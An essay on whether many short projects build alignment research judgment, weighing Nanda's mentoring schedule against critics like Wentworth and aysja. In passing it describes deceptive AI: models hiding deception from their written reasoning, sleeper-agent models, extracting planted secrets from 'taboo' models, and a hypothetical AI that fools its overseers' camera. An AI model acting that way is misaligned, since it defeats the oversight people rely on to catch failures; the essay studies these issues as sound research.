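# Many short projects and fast feedback as a way to build alignment research judgment

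## Research judgment and why alignment gives it so little feedback

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Much of this work looks like ordinary machine learning work, such as training models, running experiments and writing papers. Courses can teach a newcomer the programming and mathematics, but they do much less to teach research judgment. This is the ability to make good open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to take, which experiment to run and when to stop. Researchers usually call it research taste.

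People entering alignment research often hear that they should build research judgment by running many short projects before they commit to a long one. A short project has a fixed limit of between a day and two weeks, while a long project spends several months or more on a single question. The advice relies on feedback, since researchers learn something about their decisions from each project they finish, and learn more from finishing ten. People disagree about how much more they learn, and about which decisions.

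People care about research judgment, vague as it is, because a modest edge in it can make a large difference in what a person gets done. Suppose a project requires five open-ended choices in a row and fails if any of them is bad. A researcher who chooses well 80% of the time will succeed on about 33% of such projects, while one who chooses well 60% of the time will succeed on about 8%. Real projects are more forgiving, since people notice mistakes and back up, but the difference can still be large.

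Research taste has a narrow sense and a broad one. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did much to establish mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes by examining its activations and weights. His *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) uses the narrow sense, in which taste is roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and mentors newcomers to the field, uses the broad sense, in which taste matters whenever a project needs a decision and there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Choosing a problem is the most visible of these decisions, but they also include whether to spend another day on an odd result, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and which claim from a messy set of findings to put in the paper.

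Nanda groups these skills together because he thinks good judgment is fairly general. In his view, getting better at one part often helps with the rest, partly because every part draws on the same knowledge of the field. That may be right, but it is an important assumption. Nearly every test of taste is slow under Olah's definition, while Nanda's includes skills that a researcher can practise in a morning. Two people who disagree about whether short projects build taste could therefore have different skills in mind.

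### Quick verdicts and slow ones

The broad sense becomes easier to work with once one splits it by how soon a decision meets its outcome. A feedback loop is the cycle of deciding, seeing the outcome and adjusting, and its length is the time from decision to outcome. Nanda sorts research skills by that length, and builds a training schedule for newcomers on the ordering. Interpreting the result of a single experiment belongs to the fastest group, where feedback takes minutes to hours. Knowing when to continue with a direction and when to switch to another takes weeks. Coming up with good research ideas takes months. (He also has a group measured in days, which includes writing up results.)

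A researcher might suspect that a language model represents the mood of a text as a direction in its internal activations. To test this, she adds that direction to the activations while the model writes and checks whether the output becomes more cheerful. By the afternoon she knows whether the experiment was sensible. Two weeks later, with mixed results, she has to decide whether to continue, and she won't know for some weeks more whether she decided well. She may not know for a year or two whether finding out how models represent mood was worth anyone's time.

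Her first decision called for tactical judgment, which means choosing the next experiment or interpreting a result, and feedback comes within minutes to days. Her last called for strategic judgment about which problem or direction is worth months of work, and feedback takes months or years. The decision to carry on or switch falls between the two kinds without fitting either well.

The fastest feedback is also a little slower than it looks. Nanda marks some skills with feedback loops of minutes to hours as slow to learn, including spotting when a result only seems to support a claim. A researcher can get a plot within a minute, but she might not discover for two weeks, if ever, that a bug in the data produced the pattern. Until then, she is learning from a false result.

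Strategic feedback, on whether a line of research is worth pursuing, can take years to arrive. Some years ago, interpretability researchers, including Nanda, put considerable effort into working out how tiny networks perform algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. These were popular toy problems, deliberately simplified so that they were quick to study. Researchers got tactical feedback from their experiments daily, and some of the experiments were very successful. By September 2025, Nanda had stopped recommending this line of work to newcomers. He thought it had made its main point, that such networks are sometimes interpretable, and he was pessimistic that more specific findings would carry over from such artificial networks to real models. Other researchers may disagree.

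### A few verdicts a year

According to Olah, properly finding out whether a research idea was good requires carrying it out, which often takes months. Researchers therefore get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. A PhD student who spends four months on each idea can test fifteen in five years, but will read thousands of plots in that time. Nanda makes much the same point by comparing intuition to a neural network that starts out badly initialised and needs plenty of varied training data, which hardly exist for strategic decisions.

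Even fifteen is probably too high, because a project's outcome is only partial evidence about whether the idea behind it was good. A project can fail because of a bad idea, clumsy execution or bad luck, and the researcher often can't easily tell which. This is why Nanda wants researchers to write down predictions before they start and a post-mortem when they finish, reviewing what worked, what failed and why. With so few outcomes, it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each.

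Most of Olah's own suggestions are ways to get more feedback of lower quality. A researcher can write down a list of ideas, have a respected mentor score each from one to ten, and then discuss the ones they still disagree about after reflection. A mentor can score ten ideas in about an hour, while testing them at four months each would take more than three years. Olah claims that these scores, though noisier than experiments, are a good trade because a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of them. He does mention short projects, but as a remedy for trying to pick the perfect question before doing any hands-on work.

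Olah calls the piece a rough note and himself hardly an expert, so relying on it heavily would be a mistake. He also reprints a reply from Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, that points to a real weakness. Szegedy wrote that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as something everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since nobody hears from the people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere. Still, a mentor's score measures agreement with the mentor. If strategic feedback is as scarce as Olah says, the mentor's taste was also formed on very little of it.

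### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments in 2001. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines a kind environment as one where feedback is accurate, plentiful and links outcomes to the judgments that led to them, and a wicked one as one where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition needs feedback that is rapid as well as unequivocal, in an environment regular enough to learn from. Hogarth's favourite example of a wicked environment is the practice of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for predicting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt his patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands were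 spreading the disease from one patient to the next.

The physician got plenty of feedback, and all of it seemed to confirm that he was a brilliant diagnostician. So a wicked environment can give fast feedback, and shortening the feedback loop doesn't necessarily make a researcher's environment kinder.

The more common problem in research is probably the one Kahneman and Klein describe among finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. They often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which supports their confidence, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and easy to explain away. The same person can then be skilled at one task and merely confident at another, and can't reliably tell which is which by how sure they feel. Nobody seems to have measured this in alignment researchers, but it fits Nanda's report from mentoring that people generally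 form strong convictions about research directions well before they form correct ones.

Hogarth and colleagues later sharpened the definition, calling an environment kind when the setting where a person learns closely matches the setting where they apply the lesson. They give the example of a personnel manager who hires people based on a test. If she only hires people with high scores, she never sees how the low scorers would have done, however many people she hires. Researchers have the same problem with every idea they turn down. Olah estimates that someone who takes brainstorming seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and the rest go untested unless another group happens to publish work on them. He recommends watching for such work and comparing the results with what one expected, which provides a little of the missing feedback without having to do the project.

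On this later definition, whether a project is kind or wicked depends on how the researcher goes on to use what they learned from it. Two weeks on a toy problem may be excellent training for someone whose later work is also on toy problems.

### The hard questions

Some alignment questions can be answered quickly. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations. In an afternoon, a researcher can train one on a small model to tell true statements from false ones, then test it on statements she held back to see whether it works. She can do this because someone already knows which statements are true.

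Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects when a model is deceiving the people in charge of it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the labelled examples she would need to score it do not yet exist. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, she has to know what the model believes and wants, which is very hard to establish with present models. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has fooled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. The same is probably true of a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. If she instead instructs a model to play a deceitful character, she can't be sure that it is doing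 anything beyond following the instruction. And a prompt meant to make the model lie will sometimes change what it believes, so that it says something false without lying.

The obvious way to identify deceptive examples is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and to count an example as deceptive when the model states its intention to deceive there. Smith and colleagues accept this as sound for current models, but it labels any deception that a model keeps out of its written reasoning as honest behaviour, and more capable models may have both the ability and the motive to keep it out. They argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector built on easy cases works on strategic ones, though they don't predict that it will fail.

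That paper is about the models of its day. Hard questions are alignment questions whose answers nobody can check soon on existing systems. The standard example is whether a given method would keep a system honest once it is more capable than its overseers. This is harder to check than a deception detector for current models, because researchers lack the system as well as the labels. Even if they had the system, watching its behaviour wouldn't settle much, since a sufficiently capable schemer would look very like an honest model. A researcher who bets on a method for this problem is using strategic judgment in its purest form. She won't find out whether she was right in four months, or even four years, unless such systems exist by then. If they do, a wrong answer could do great harm.

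Advocates of short projects hold that when feedback is this scarce, newcomers learn most by finishing many small projects and getting feedback on each. Critics answer that problems with quick feedback are unlike the ones that matter most, so working on them may train the wrong judgment and encourage streetlighting, which is working on a problem because progress on it is easy to see. Others accept much of that criticism and conclude that researchers should build fast tests for the hard questions.

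## The case for many short projects first

Nanda's training schedule for people who want to do mechanistic interpretability, which he last revised in September 2025, gives the fullest version of the advice. Newcomers start with the skills that have the fastest feedback and practise them on short projects.

### The schedule

Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time they code a small language model from scratch, learn a handful of standard techniques, and read at least one paper properly while skimming others. He sets a limit because he often sees people from academic backgrounds spend months reading before they write any code. Newcomers won't feel ready when the month ends, but he wants them to start a project anyway, since they will learn from it which gaps in their knowledge matter.

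For the next two to four weeks she does throwaway projects of one to five days each, which makes two to twenty projects at five working days a week. She doesn't have to write them up or worry about originality. In a typical project she repeats a published result and extends it a little. For example, she might take the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and check whether it holds in a newer model. In other projects she starts from odd behaviour, with no hypothesis. Nanda wants people to do some of these too, because the style is less familiar.

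After that she works in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, she does a post-mortem and decides whether to continue the project, and by default she switches to a new one. A project that keeps going well gets more sprints and eventually becomes a long project. She now also starts practising the slower skills, such as coming up with ideas and writing for other researchers.

Someone who followed this for half a year might spend four weeks on basics, four on throwaway projects and eighteen on sprints. She would finish 4 to 20 throwaway projects and 9 to 18 sprints, so she would look back on her decisions at least 13 times in six months. Olah's estimate was a few pieces of feedback a year. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because several sprints on one project test a single idea, and five days test an idea less thoroughly than four months do.

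### Working inside a short project

At the start of a project, Nanda wants her to gain as much information per hour as she can. He says people often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, and that newcomers wrongly feel they need a plan throughout. If her experiments run quickly, she should be making a new plot every few minutes. Before starting anything that takes over half an hour, she should stop and ask whether something faster would teach her as much. If she has learned nothing in two hours, she changes her approach, and after two or three dead ends she can change the problem. (The limits are looser in later sprints, at about five hours for an approach and two days for a project.)

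Someone who follows these rules too eagerly will drop every problem at the first difficulty and never learn how to get unstuck. Nanda also warns against this. He suggests simple remedies, such as reading the model's raw outputs, changing the prompt, or setting a five-minute timer and listing things to try.

Once she has a hypothesis, she should assume it is false until she has tried hard to disprove it, especially if it is exciting. Nanda's reasoning is Bayesian. Most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones are exciting, so excitement is evidence against a result. Suppose half of her 100 results are true. Five of the 50 true ones look exciting, and so do 15 of the 50 false ones, because bugs and flukes can produce striking plots. Only 5 of the 20 exciting results are true, so learning that a result is exciting should lower her confidence in it from 50% to 25%. These numbers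 are made up, but her confidence should fall whenever false results look exciting more often than true ones.

The project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour, which is about an eighth of the working time for a one-day project. Spending that long reviewing work a researcher is about to throw away makes sense only if the lessons are the main product.

### Five days with a model that keeps a secret

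One of Nanda's suggested starter projects uses a public model organism, a model that someone has deliberately given a known flaw so that others can test methods for finding it. Bartosz Cywiński has released "taboo" models, each with a secret word trained into it, and the task is to recover the word by as many methods as possible. Suppose a newcomer spends five days on this.

On Monday she talks to one of the models. She writes down a prediction that asking directly for its secret word will fail and that role-play will get it out. After fifty messages, neither approach has worked. She then writes the opening of the model's answer herself, up to "my secret word is", and lets the model continue, but it still avoids the word. By lunchtime she has seen the outcome of three guesses. She will get no feedback on her choice of project, because she took it from Nanda's list.

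On Tuesday she examines the model's internals with the logit lens, a technique that turns the activations at each layer into a ranking of likely next words. After two hours of nonsense, she stops adjusting the method, checks her inputs, and finds that she used the wrong conversation format for this model. Nanda specifically warns about this mistake because it can degrade results only slightly and so go unnoticed. Once she fixes the format, "moon" appears near the top of the ranking at one of the middle layers, and she is thrilled.

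She spends Wednesday trying to disprove the result. Her prompts mentioned the night sky, so perhaps any model would rank "moon" highly. She also picked that layer after seeing the word there, and she has tried only one model. So she runs the same prompts through the original model, which has no secret word, and "moon" ranks far down the list. Then she fixes the layer in advance and tries six other taboo models. The method finds the secret word in two of them. Within a day, she has learned that she interpreted Tuesday's plot correctly for that model, but that it was too early to hope she had a general method.

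On Thursday she can either investigate why the method failed on four models or try a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, ideally each with a readable meaning. She investigates the failures. In two of them the word was there, but her code missed it because the model's vocabulary stores it with a space in front. This was a good use of a day, but she has only partial feedback on her decision because she doesn't know what she would have learned from the autoencoder.

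She tries the sparse autoencoder on Friday morning and counts how many of the seven secret words each method found, with plain prompting as the baseline. In her post-mortem that afternoon, she compares her notes with what happened and sees that she expected too much from role-play and spent two hours on nonsense before checking her inputs. In her next project she will check the inputs first.

She could learn this much in a week partly because someone had planted the word, so she could check whether each guess was right. By Friday she had seen how her choices of prompt, control and interpretation turned out. She still doesn't know whether recovering planted words is a problem worth months of work, or whether any of her methods would find a secret that nobody had planted, and she wouldn't learn either from five more projects like this one.

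### Why more projects should improve judgment

Nanda bases his argument on a comparison between a researcher's intuition and a neural network in training. The network improves faster if it gets more data or learns more from each piece. Short projects provide more data. Written predictions and post-mortems help researchers learn more from each project, because there is much more to learn from a failed project than the fact that it failed.

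The comparison also explains why he thinks a mentor is probably the biggest accelerator. A researcher learning only from her own projects resembles a system trained by reinforcement learning, which acts, waits and then gets a score that doesn't show which of its actions earned it. A mentor provides labelled data, because she can ask whether to run experiment A or experiment B and get an answer, with reasons, before running either. Nanda suggests that she write down the mentor's likely answers before each meeting and, when she is wrong, find out what the mentor knew that she didn't. She can do something similar with papers by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then reading on. Papers are biased data, since failures are seldom published, and Nanda adds that many published results are flawed or false.

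Fast feedback alone doesn't favor many short projects over one long one, because a researcher who spends four months on a single question also sees new plots every day. The case for short projects has to rest on their variety and on the practice they give with the whole research cycle. Nanda says intuition needs diverse data, and a thousand plots of the same model on the same question are nearly copies of one another. In a month of short projects, a researcher might start, get stuck, recover and decide to stop ten times, while a colleague on a long project does some of these once. That seems a good argument for using short projects to build the skills in the middle of Nanda's range, like exploring without getting stuck. They help little with strategic judgment, because ten short projects provide no data on whether a direction was worth a year of work.

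Nanda tells beginners to more or less ignore taste at first, and to get around their lack of it by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, which he calls cheating but recommends. He also tells them to expect strategic judgment to develop more slowly than experimental skill, and not to blame themselves when it does. A critic who points out that twenty short projects won't teach anyone to choose a research direction doesn't yet disagree with him.

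He claims that the fast skills are a foundation for the slow ones, and that someone who has them will learn taste more easily later. This is plausible, since it is hard to judge whether an idea is promising without knowing what experiments can show. His evidence is his own experience, which includes supervising more than twenty papers. He presents the schedule as a reasonable way to learn research and says there is no single correct one.

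Interpretability may also suit a schedule of short projects unusually well. In an earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda told newcomers that once they know the basics, they should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes, unlike in normal machine learning. A field where each experiment takes a week would need a different schedule.

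### Fast tests in the rest of the field

Other alignment researchers had already been giving related advice, though they mostly argued for early experiments and said less about the number of projects. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, lists what he looks for in collaborators, with a rough weight for each item. He gives 10% to working out which high-level directions matter and 70% to getting ideas to work quickly. His example of doing this really well is a collaborator who discusses an idea with him one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

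Perez gets this speed by trying the quickest test first. A researcher who wants a model to do a new task begins with 10 to 100 messages in a chat window. If that isn't enough, she adds worked examples to the prompt, and then tries generating many answers and keeping the best. She trains the model on examples only after that, and leaves reinforcement learning until last because it is slow and needs complicated code. Perez also wants frequent experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, look at the results in the morning and have the next one ready by night. He thinks working this way can yield ten or more times as much information in the same time.

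Perez claims that judgment improves with volume. Often nobody can tell which of twenty reasonable ideas will work, so a researcher has to try many of them, and doing so makes her much better at picking the right experiment the first time. Perez says he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly six months into doing research, and he thinks most people can become good by these criteria in 6 to 18 months.

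The weights need careful interpretation, however, because they describe what a supervisor wants from collaborators, and Perez often sets the direction for junior ones. He also excludes interpretability from the list and treats project selection as important but separate from his advice on how to do research.

In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says he often spends a day on experiments, writes up the results and the motivation, and sends the document to colleagues, whose reactions help him decide whether to continue. This gives experienced people something concrete to react to, and much of the strategic feedback comes from them. He accepts that starting from whatever seems to work is probably less effective for junior researchers who have no mentor to check their direction. He also finds experiments less useful when the uncertainty isn't empirical. Before Anthropic's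 work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training sometimes failed to remove, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of model organism would be worth building. Perez says this is partly how they arrived at sleeper agents.

A reader of Perez's tips has since asked whether speed still matters so much, now that anyone with an AI agent can run a batch of experiments from an idea and the hard part is keeping a sense of direction. This seriously challenges the schedule too. Short projects take less work with agents, so a newcomer can do more of them, but agents also take over much of the coding and debugging that short projects teach best. She would still need to notice that "moon" might come from her own prompt, but the time she once spent learning to write the experiment may now be less valuable.

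Lawrence Chan wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023) for newcomers who read a few papers, combined the ideas into an ambitious plan and spent months on it before finding that the parts didn't work. By touching reality he means getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually from an experiment and sometimes from a proof, but not just writing code. He gives four reasons to do it early: newcomers' ideas may be bad, the published ideas they build on may be bad too, their tools may not work as they think, and a concrete example makes it easier for other people to understand them. He mainly recommends finding whatever could make the project fail and testing that first.

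Chan once spent a month on a language model built around tree-shaped sentences, mostly on implementation details, when a small artificial task could have shown him the problem sooner. He and others then spent several months unsuccessfully trying to teach a system people's values with Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent uncertainty about their own parameters. A few months later, an engineer at the same research centre found that many such methods, including theirs, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks he would have saved a lot of effort by trying some toy problems himself. He later cautioned that results on toy examples alone are not enough.

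In December 2024 Chan reviewed his advice and judged that the core idea had held up, but he no longer actively recommended the post. Alignment research had become much more empirical by then, and others had published the same advice. MAIA, a student alignment group at MIT, now lists designing fast experimental loops as a learning objective for a course. But the advice's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Chan attributes part of the change to Anthropic's growing importance as an employer, since junior applicants know they must show they can produce machine learning results quickly.

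### A verdict that took years

Adrià Garriga-Alonso's experience, which he describes in *Two rules for good research taste*, shows how late feedback can keep a researcher on a failing approach for years. As a young researcher he was good at programming but fascinated by methods with deep mathematical justification. He believed that mastering mathematics few others could follow would give him access to truths few others had. He spent years on Bayesian machine learning, tried basically every idea in the field, and had to master it before he understood why, in his view, it would never work. He found this extremely depressing and felt that the professors and senior researchers must have known. He now avoids any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and is promising but lacks impressive results, and prefers to build on technology that clearly works.

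Garriga-Alonso's story and Chan's, which involve the same family of methods, both support early testing. They aren't entirely independent, since Garriga-Alonso commented on a draft of Chan's post. It is less clear that short projects would have helped Garriga-Alonso. He had plenty of technical success, and drafted a paper on a new method that he says was much faster and more precise than the usual ones for its narrow task. A series of five-day projects within Bayesian machine learning might have given him more such successes and more reasons to stay. To find out sooner that the field was a poor bet, he needed a quick comparison with ordinary methods on tasks people cared about, or a few weeks working on something else.

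A software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022 made a smaller mistake of the same kind, spending 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on one risky group project. The group produced a workshop paper, but the developer thinks they should have stopped months earlier and published what they had, because the extra time didn't improve the results. The developer now advises starting with projects of one to two months, which is still several times longer than anything in Nanda's first round.

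### Conviction before accuracy

One objection is that doing many short projects could build beginners' confidence faster than their judgment. Nanda accepts that conviction usually comes first, and thinks some of it is useful because it keeps people going through the long stretches when nothing works.

Nanda thinks the best cure for being too attached to an idea is being wrong. It is often good, in his view, for a novice to pursue something she feels sure will be spectacular once or twice and discover that it isn't. A five-day project limits the loss to a week. She should write down beforehand why she thinks the idea is good, so that she can't quietly revise her reasons afterwards. Nanda often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas and take criticism badly, and he finds that seeing a few of their exciting ideas fail tends to help them a lot.

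The reply works well for beliefs that can be proved wrong within a week. The newcomer who thought on Tuesday that she had a general method had learned by Wednesday evening that she didn't, and she will probably be more cautious about early success next time. But suppose she also came away convinced that recovering planted words is the way to make AI systems safe. Nothing in the five days could have shown her that this was wrong, and a good week would only have made her more certain of it.

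## The case that short projects teach the wrong judgment

Critics of fast feedback think much of the alignment field is in that newcomer's position, encouraged by good results that don't test whether the research direction matters. They have mostly argued this on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. They usually discuss how the whole field works, not Nanda's schedule, so it isn't obvious which of their arguments count against it.

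The critics claim that quick results determine who stays in the field, that researchers turn away from problems with no obvious starting point, and that practice with quick feedback builds the wrong habits for a young science. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept the first and still think that short projects are excellent training.

### Alice leaves and Bob stays

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth retells the joke behind the term "streetlighting", in which a drunk loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are doing the same, choosing easy problems and leaving alone the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

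Wentworth explains it with two imaginary computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. Bob spends a few months on debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter for survival, but that is very hard to measure, while his results are easy to see.

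Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Every six months, 80% of the people on the hard problem leave, and so do 20% of those on the easy one. After a year, 2 people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, so about 94% of those who remain are working on the easy problem, though nobody's judgment has become worse. Alice's judgment was rather good, since she needed only a few months to see that she was making no progress. So this first claim is about the field's incentives, and it would hold however well people trained.

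Wentworth thinks companies select views in the same way. He imagines the head of an AI lab who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. After hearing two prominent safety thinkers, the lab head adopts the views that can be stretched to permit racing. Those views can spread without either thinker changing their mind.

Short projects could make the selection harsher. Alice took months to learn why ELK is hard, so a five-day project would have gone badly without teaching her why. If she switched projects by default after each sprint, she would probably never have spent more than two weeks on it. Selection could also affect what newcomers learn, because if most available mentors are like Bob, newcomers will learn to agree with them. Wentworth doesn't make this argument, and nobody seems to have checked whether it happens.

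The story of Alice and Bob also can't show that Bob chose badly. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, since the selection would look the same whether or not they were. He mostly assumes they aren't and refers readers to other essays for the argument, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages.

One commenter under the essay challenged this assumption and called the verdict on ELK and debate massively overconfident. Theorists can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but the commenter didn't think the popular objections to ELK and debate came close to doing so. Worst-case arguments may also have little bearing on the cases researchers meet in practice. For example, nobody knows an efficient method for the general travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of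 cities, but restricted versions can have one. Another commenter applied this to Alice, arguing that ELK might be unsolvable in the worst case but solvable for neural networks, in which case her decision to leave was a big mistake.

The first commenter also pointed to experiments, including work by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. It seems right that researchers who thought debate was hopeless would never have run them, and that is a good reason not to let theoretical objections end a line of research early. But it doesn't show that Bob is on the right track. Wentworth could accept every result on current models and still doubt that debate would work when the debaters are far more capable than the judge.

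### Carol turns back

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems. His third character, Carol, is learning about ELK when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In an extreme case nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so researchers would have no failures to learn from and no reliable signal to train on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this the first moment she thinks about the real problem. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, and she goes back to something easier.

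Any reasons Carol gives for choosing the easier problem come after the choice. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may call the easier version useful progress, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth offers little evidence for this. He mentions in passing a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in a single attempt, and very reliably added an assumption and declared the level impossible without it.

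This account can also explain away almost any defence. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if argued out of the first. But scientists simplify problems all the time, and a researcher with a good reason to do so would defend the choice much as Carol does. It seems fairer to ask whether Carol ever comes back to the full problem.

A theorist made roughly this argument in another LessWrong discussion, about interpretability. The theorist granted that working on simpler things first may build skills and tools that later help with the hard parts, which is close to Nanda's argument for short projects. But the theorist wanted people to keep work that addresses the hard parts separate from work that might do so one day, and saw little sign of researchers moving quickly from one to the other. The other participant expected the most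 useful research to begin when someone tries something very simple, gets an odd result and follows it up. On that view, looking at many things quickly is promising even when no single one of them is. The theorist agreed, provided researchers were looking at the right objects, but doubted that today's language models were the right objects.

Wentworth's critic in the comments also argued that anyone who drops ELK or debate because a theoretical objection looks fatal is flinching too, from the messy work of finding out by experiment. I think this is the best reply to the story of Carol. She still made a mistake, but preferring theory wouldn't protect someone from making a similar one.

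Carol's case, unlike Alice's and Bob's, raises a question about training. She makes a bad strategic decision, then gets results because the problem is easier, which rewards the decision. A newcomer on Nanda's schedule may change the problem after two or three dead ends, which is sensible when she has five days and is mainly practicing. It would be a poor habit to bring to a problem where everyone is stuck at first. Nobody seems to have tested whether short projects create this habit, and Nanda does warn newcomers against giving up too quickly.

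Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, rather than give newcomers longer projects. In his experience, such people see ways to approach the hard problems where others see none. He has also tried training people, and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, the length of a newcomer's first projects matters much less than what they studied beforehand. The commenter who defended debate would welcome more such people, but thinks the field's deepest insights have come mainly from borrowing from economics, game theory, evolutionary biology and physics, rather than from raw ability.

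### When failures stay hidden

The difficulty that stopped Carol is central to Wentworth's earlier essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if AI developers can do the same with alignment, humanity will probably survive, since people are good at fixing problems they can see. He thinks the dangerous cases are mostly those where this loop fails, so he wants researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe to focus on them.

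Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its developers check on the diamond through a camera. One version of the system lets a thief in and shows the camera a picture of the diamond. The developers see a diamond, record a success and train the next version to do the same. Each round of feedback makes the problem worse while giving them more evidence that they are doing well, as happened to the physician who carried typhoid from bed to bed.

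This suggests that short projects could mislead newcomers, as well as failing to teach them strategic judgment. In a good starter project, such as the one with the taboo models, mistakes come to light. After twenty such projects, a newcomer might assume that a project with no visible failure has succeeded, and that assumption fails in exactly the cases Wentworth worries about. A few early successes that fail on the next model, as the "moon" result did, could instead make her more suspicious of good news. Which lesson she learns probably depends a lot on her mentor and her post-mortems.

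The commenter who defended debate also replied to this essay, arguing that people often decide iterative design has failed when it only seemed difficult and they stopped at the first apparent hurdle. Wentworth's argument does need a reason to think that the loop will break in a given case. Sensor tampering is one such reason for some systems, but it doesn't follow that experiments are useless for every hard question.

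### Looking for a question

In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong's software, proposed that people could get better at confusing problems by inventing good feedback loops and practising with them. In the critics' most direct claim about learning, a commenter called aysja objected that feedback loops work well in engineering but badly in early science, and that putting them first could do real harm in alignment.

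A feedback loop in the original sense needs a goal, a way to check whether the system has reached it, and a way to move the system closer. An engineer building a bridge has all three. Early in a science, people don't know what they are aiming at, and much of the work is coming up with possibilities nobody has considered. According to aysja, alignment is at this stage because researchers have no precise and agreed account of intelligence, agency or deception. Smith and colleagues had trouble labelling examples of strategic deception, which fits this description.

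When Charles Darwin joined the voyage of the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all other naturalists, that species were permanent. He got some quick feedback during the voyage, for example by predicting rock formations before he reached them, and aysja accepts that this may have made him a better observer. But nobody could have scored him on how close he was to the idea that species change, because he wasn't yet considering it. Physics puzzles wouldn't have helped much either, because whoever writes a puzzle has already found the right question.

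The harm, according to aysja, comes from the pressure to have something to show. Early scientific work can require a person to stay confused for years, and the confusion is often too vague to explain to anyone else. A researcher who must produce checkable results will either avoid confusing questions or replace them with the nearest well-defined ones. For example, a newcomer puzzled about what it would mean for a language model to want something could instead test how often a model completes a task after an interruption, and have results within a week. The results might be good, but she may never return to her original question.

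In a separate discussion, aysja objected to the advice that a theorist should be able to point to concrete units of progress over days or weeks. After Darwin accepted that species change, he spent about a year and a half trying to work out why. A few months in, he saw that breeders change animals by selecting which ones reproduce. He needed much longer to see how selection could happen in nature. In between he read, wrote and talked to breeders, with little obvious progress. If he had worked in two-week sprints, with switching projects as the default, he would have had to decide about 39 times whether to continue.

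That comparison is a little unfair to Nanda, who wrote his schedule for beginners. Darwin is also a single successful case, so Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies. The example shows that good work can look unproductive for a long time, but it doesn't help a newcomer judge whether her own unproductive months are part of good work.

### Trivial problems and Faraday

Adam Scholl, who shares much of aysja's view, accepts that most work that founded a new science involved feedback from the world in some way, but thinks it often looked nothing like normal scientific practice. He finds it hard to imagine Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback from existing systems. In a comment on Arnold's post, he said that most people he had seen practising with tight feedback were working on trivial problems, such as simple video games or already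 solved science questions. He thought some of the skill might transfer, but guessed that it would mostly transfer to other trivial problems, where people already know the answer or how to look for it.

If that guess is right, a newcomer who spends a week recovering planted words mainly gets better at that task. But Arnold replied that he had barely heard of anyone seriously using solved problems to practice thinking, so there was little experience to judge the guess by.

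Scholl expected a strong focus on quickly checkable claims to make researchers worse at finding the next question in a field with no settled theory, but he admitted that Michael Faraday's work counts against this objection. Faraday was excellent at finding such questions, and he also had excellent feedback from his experiments on electricity. Scholl acknowledged that he might be missing something.

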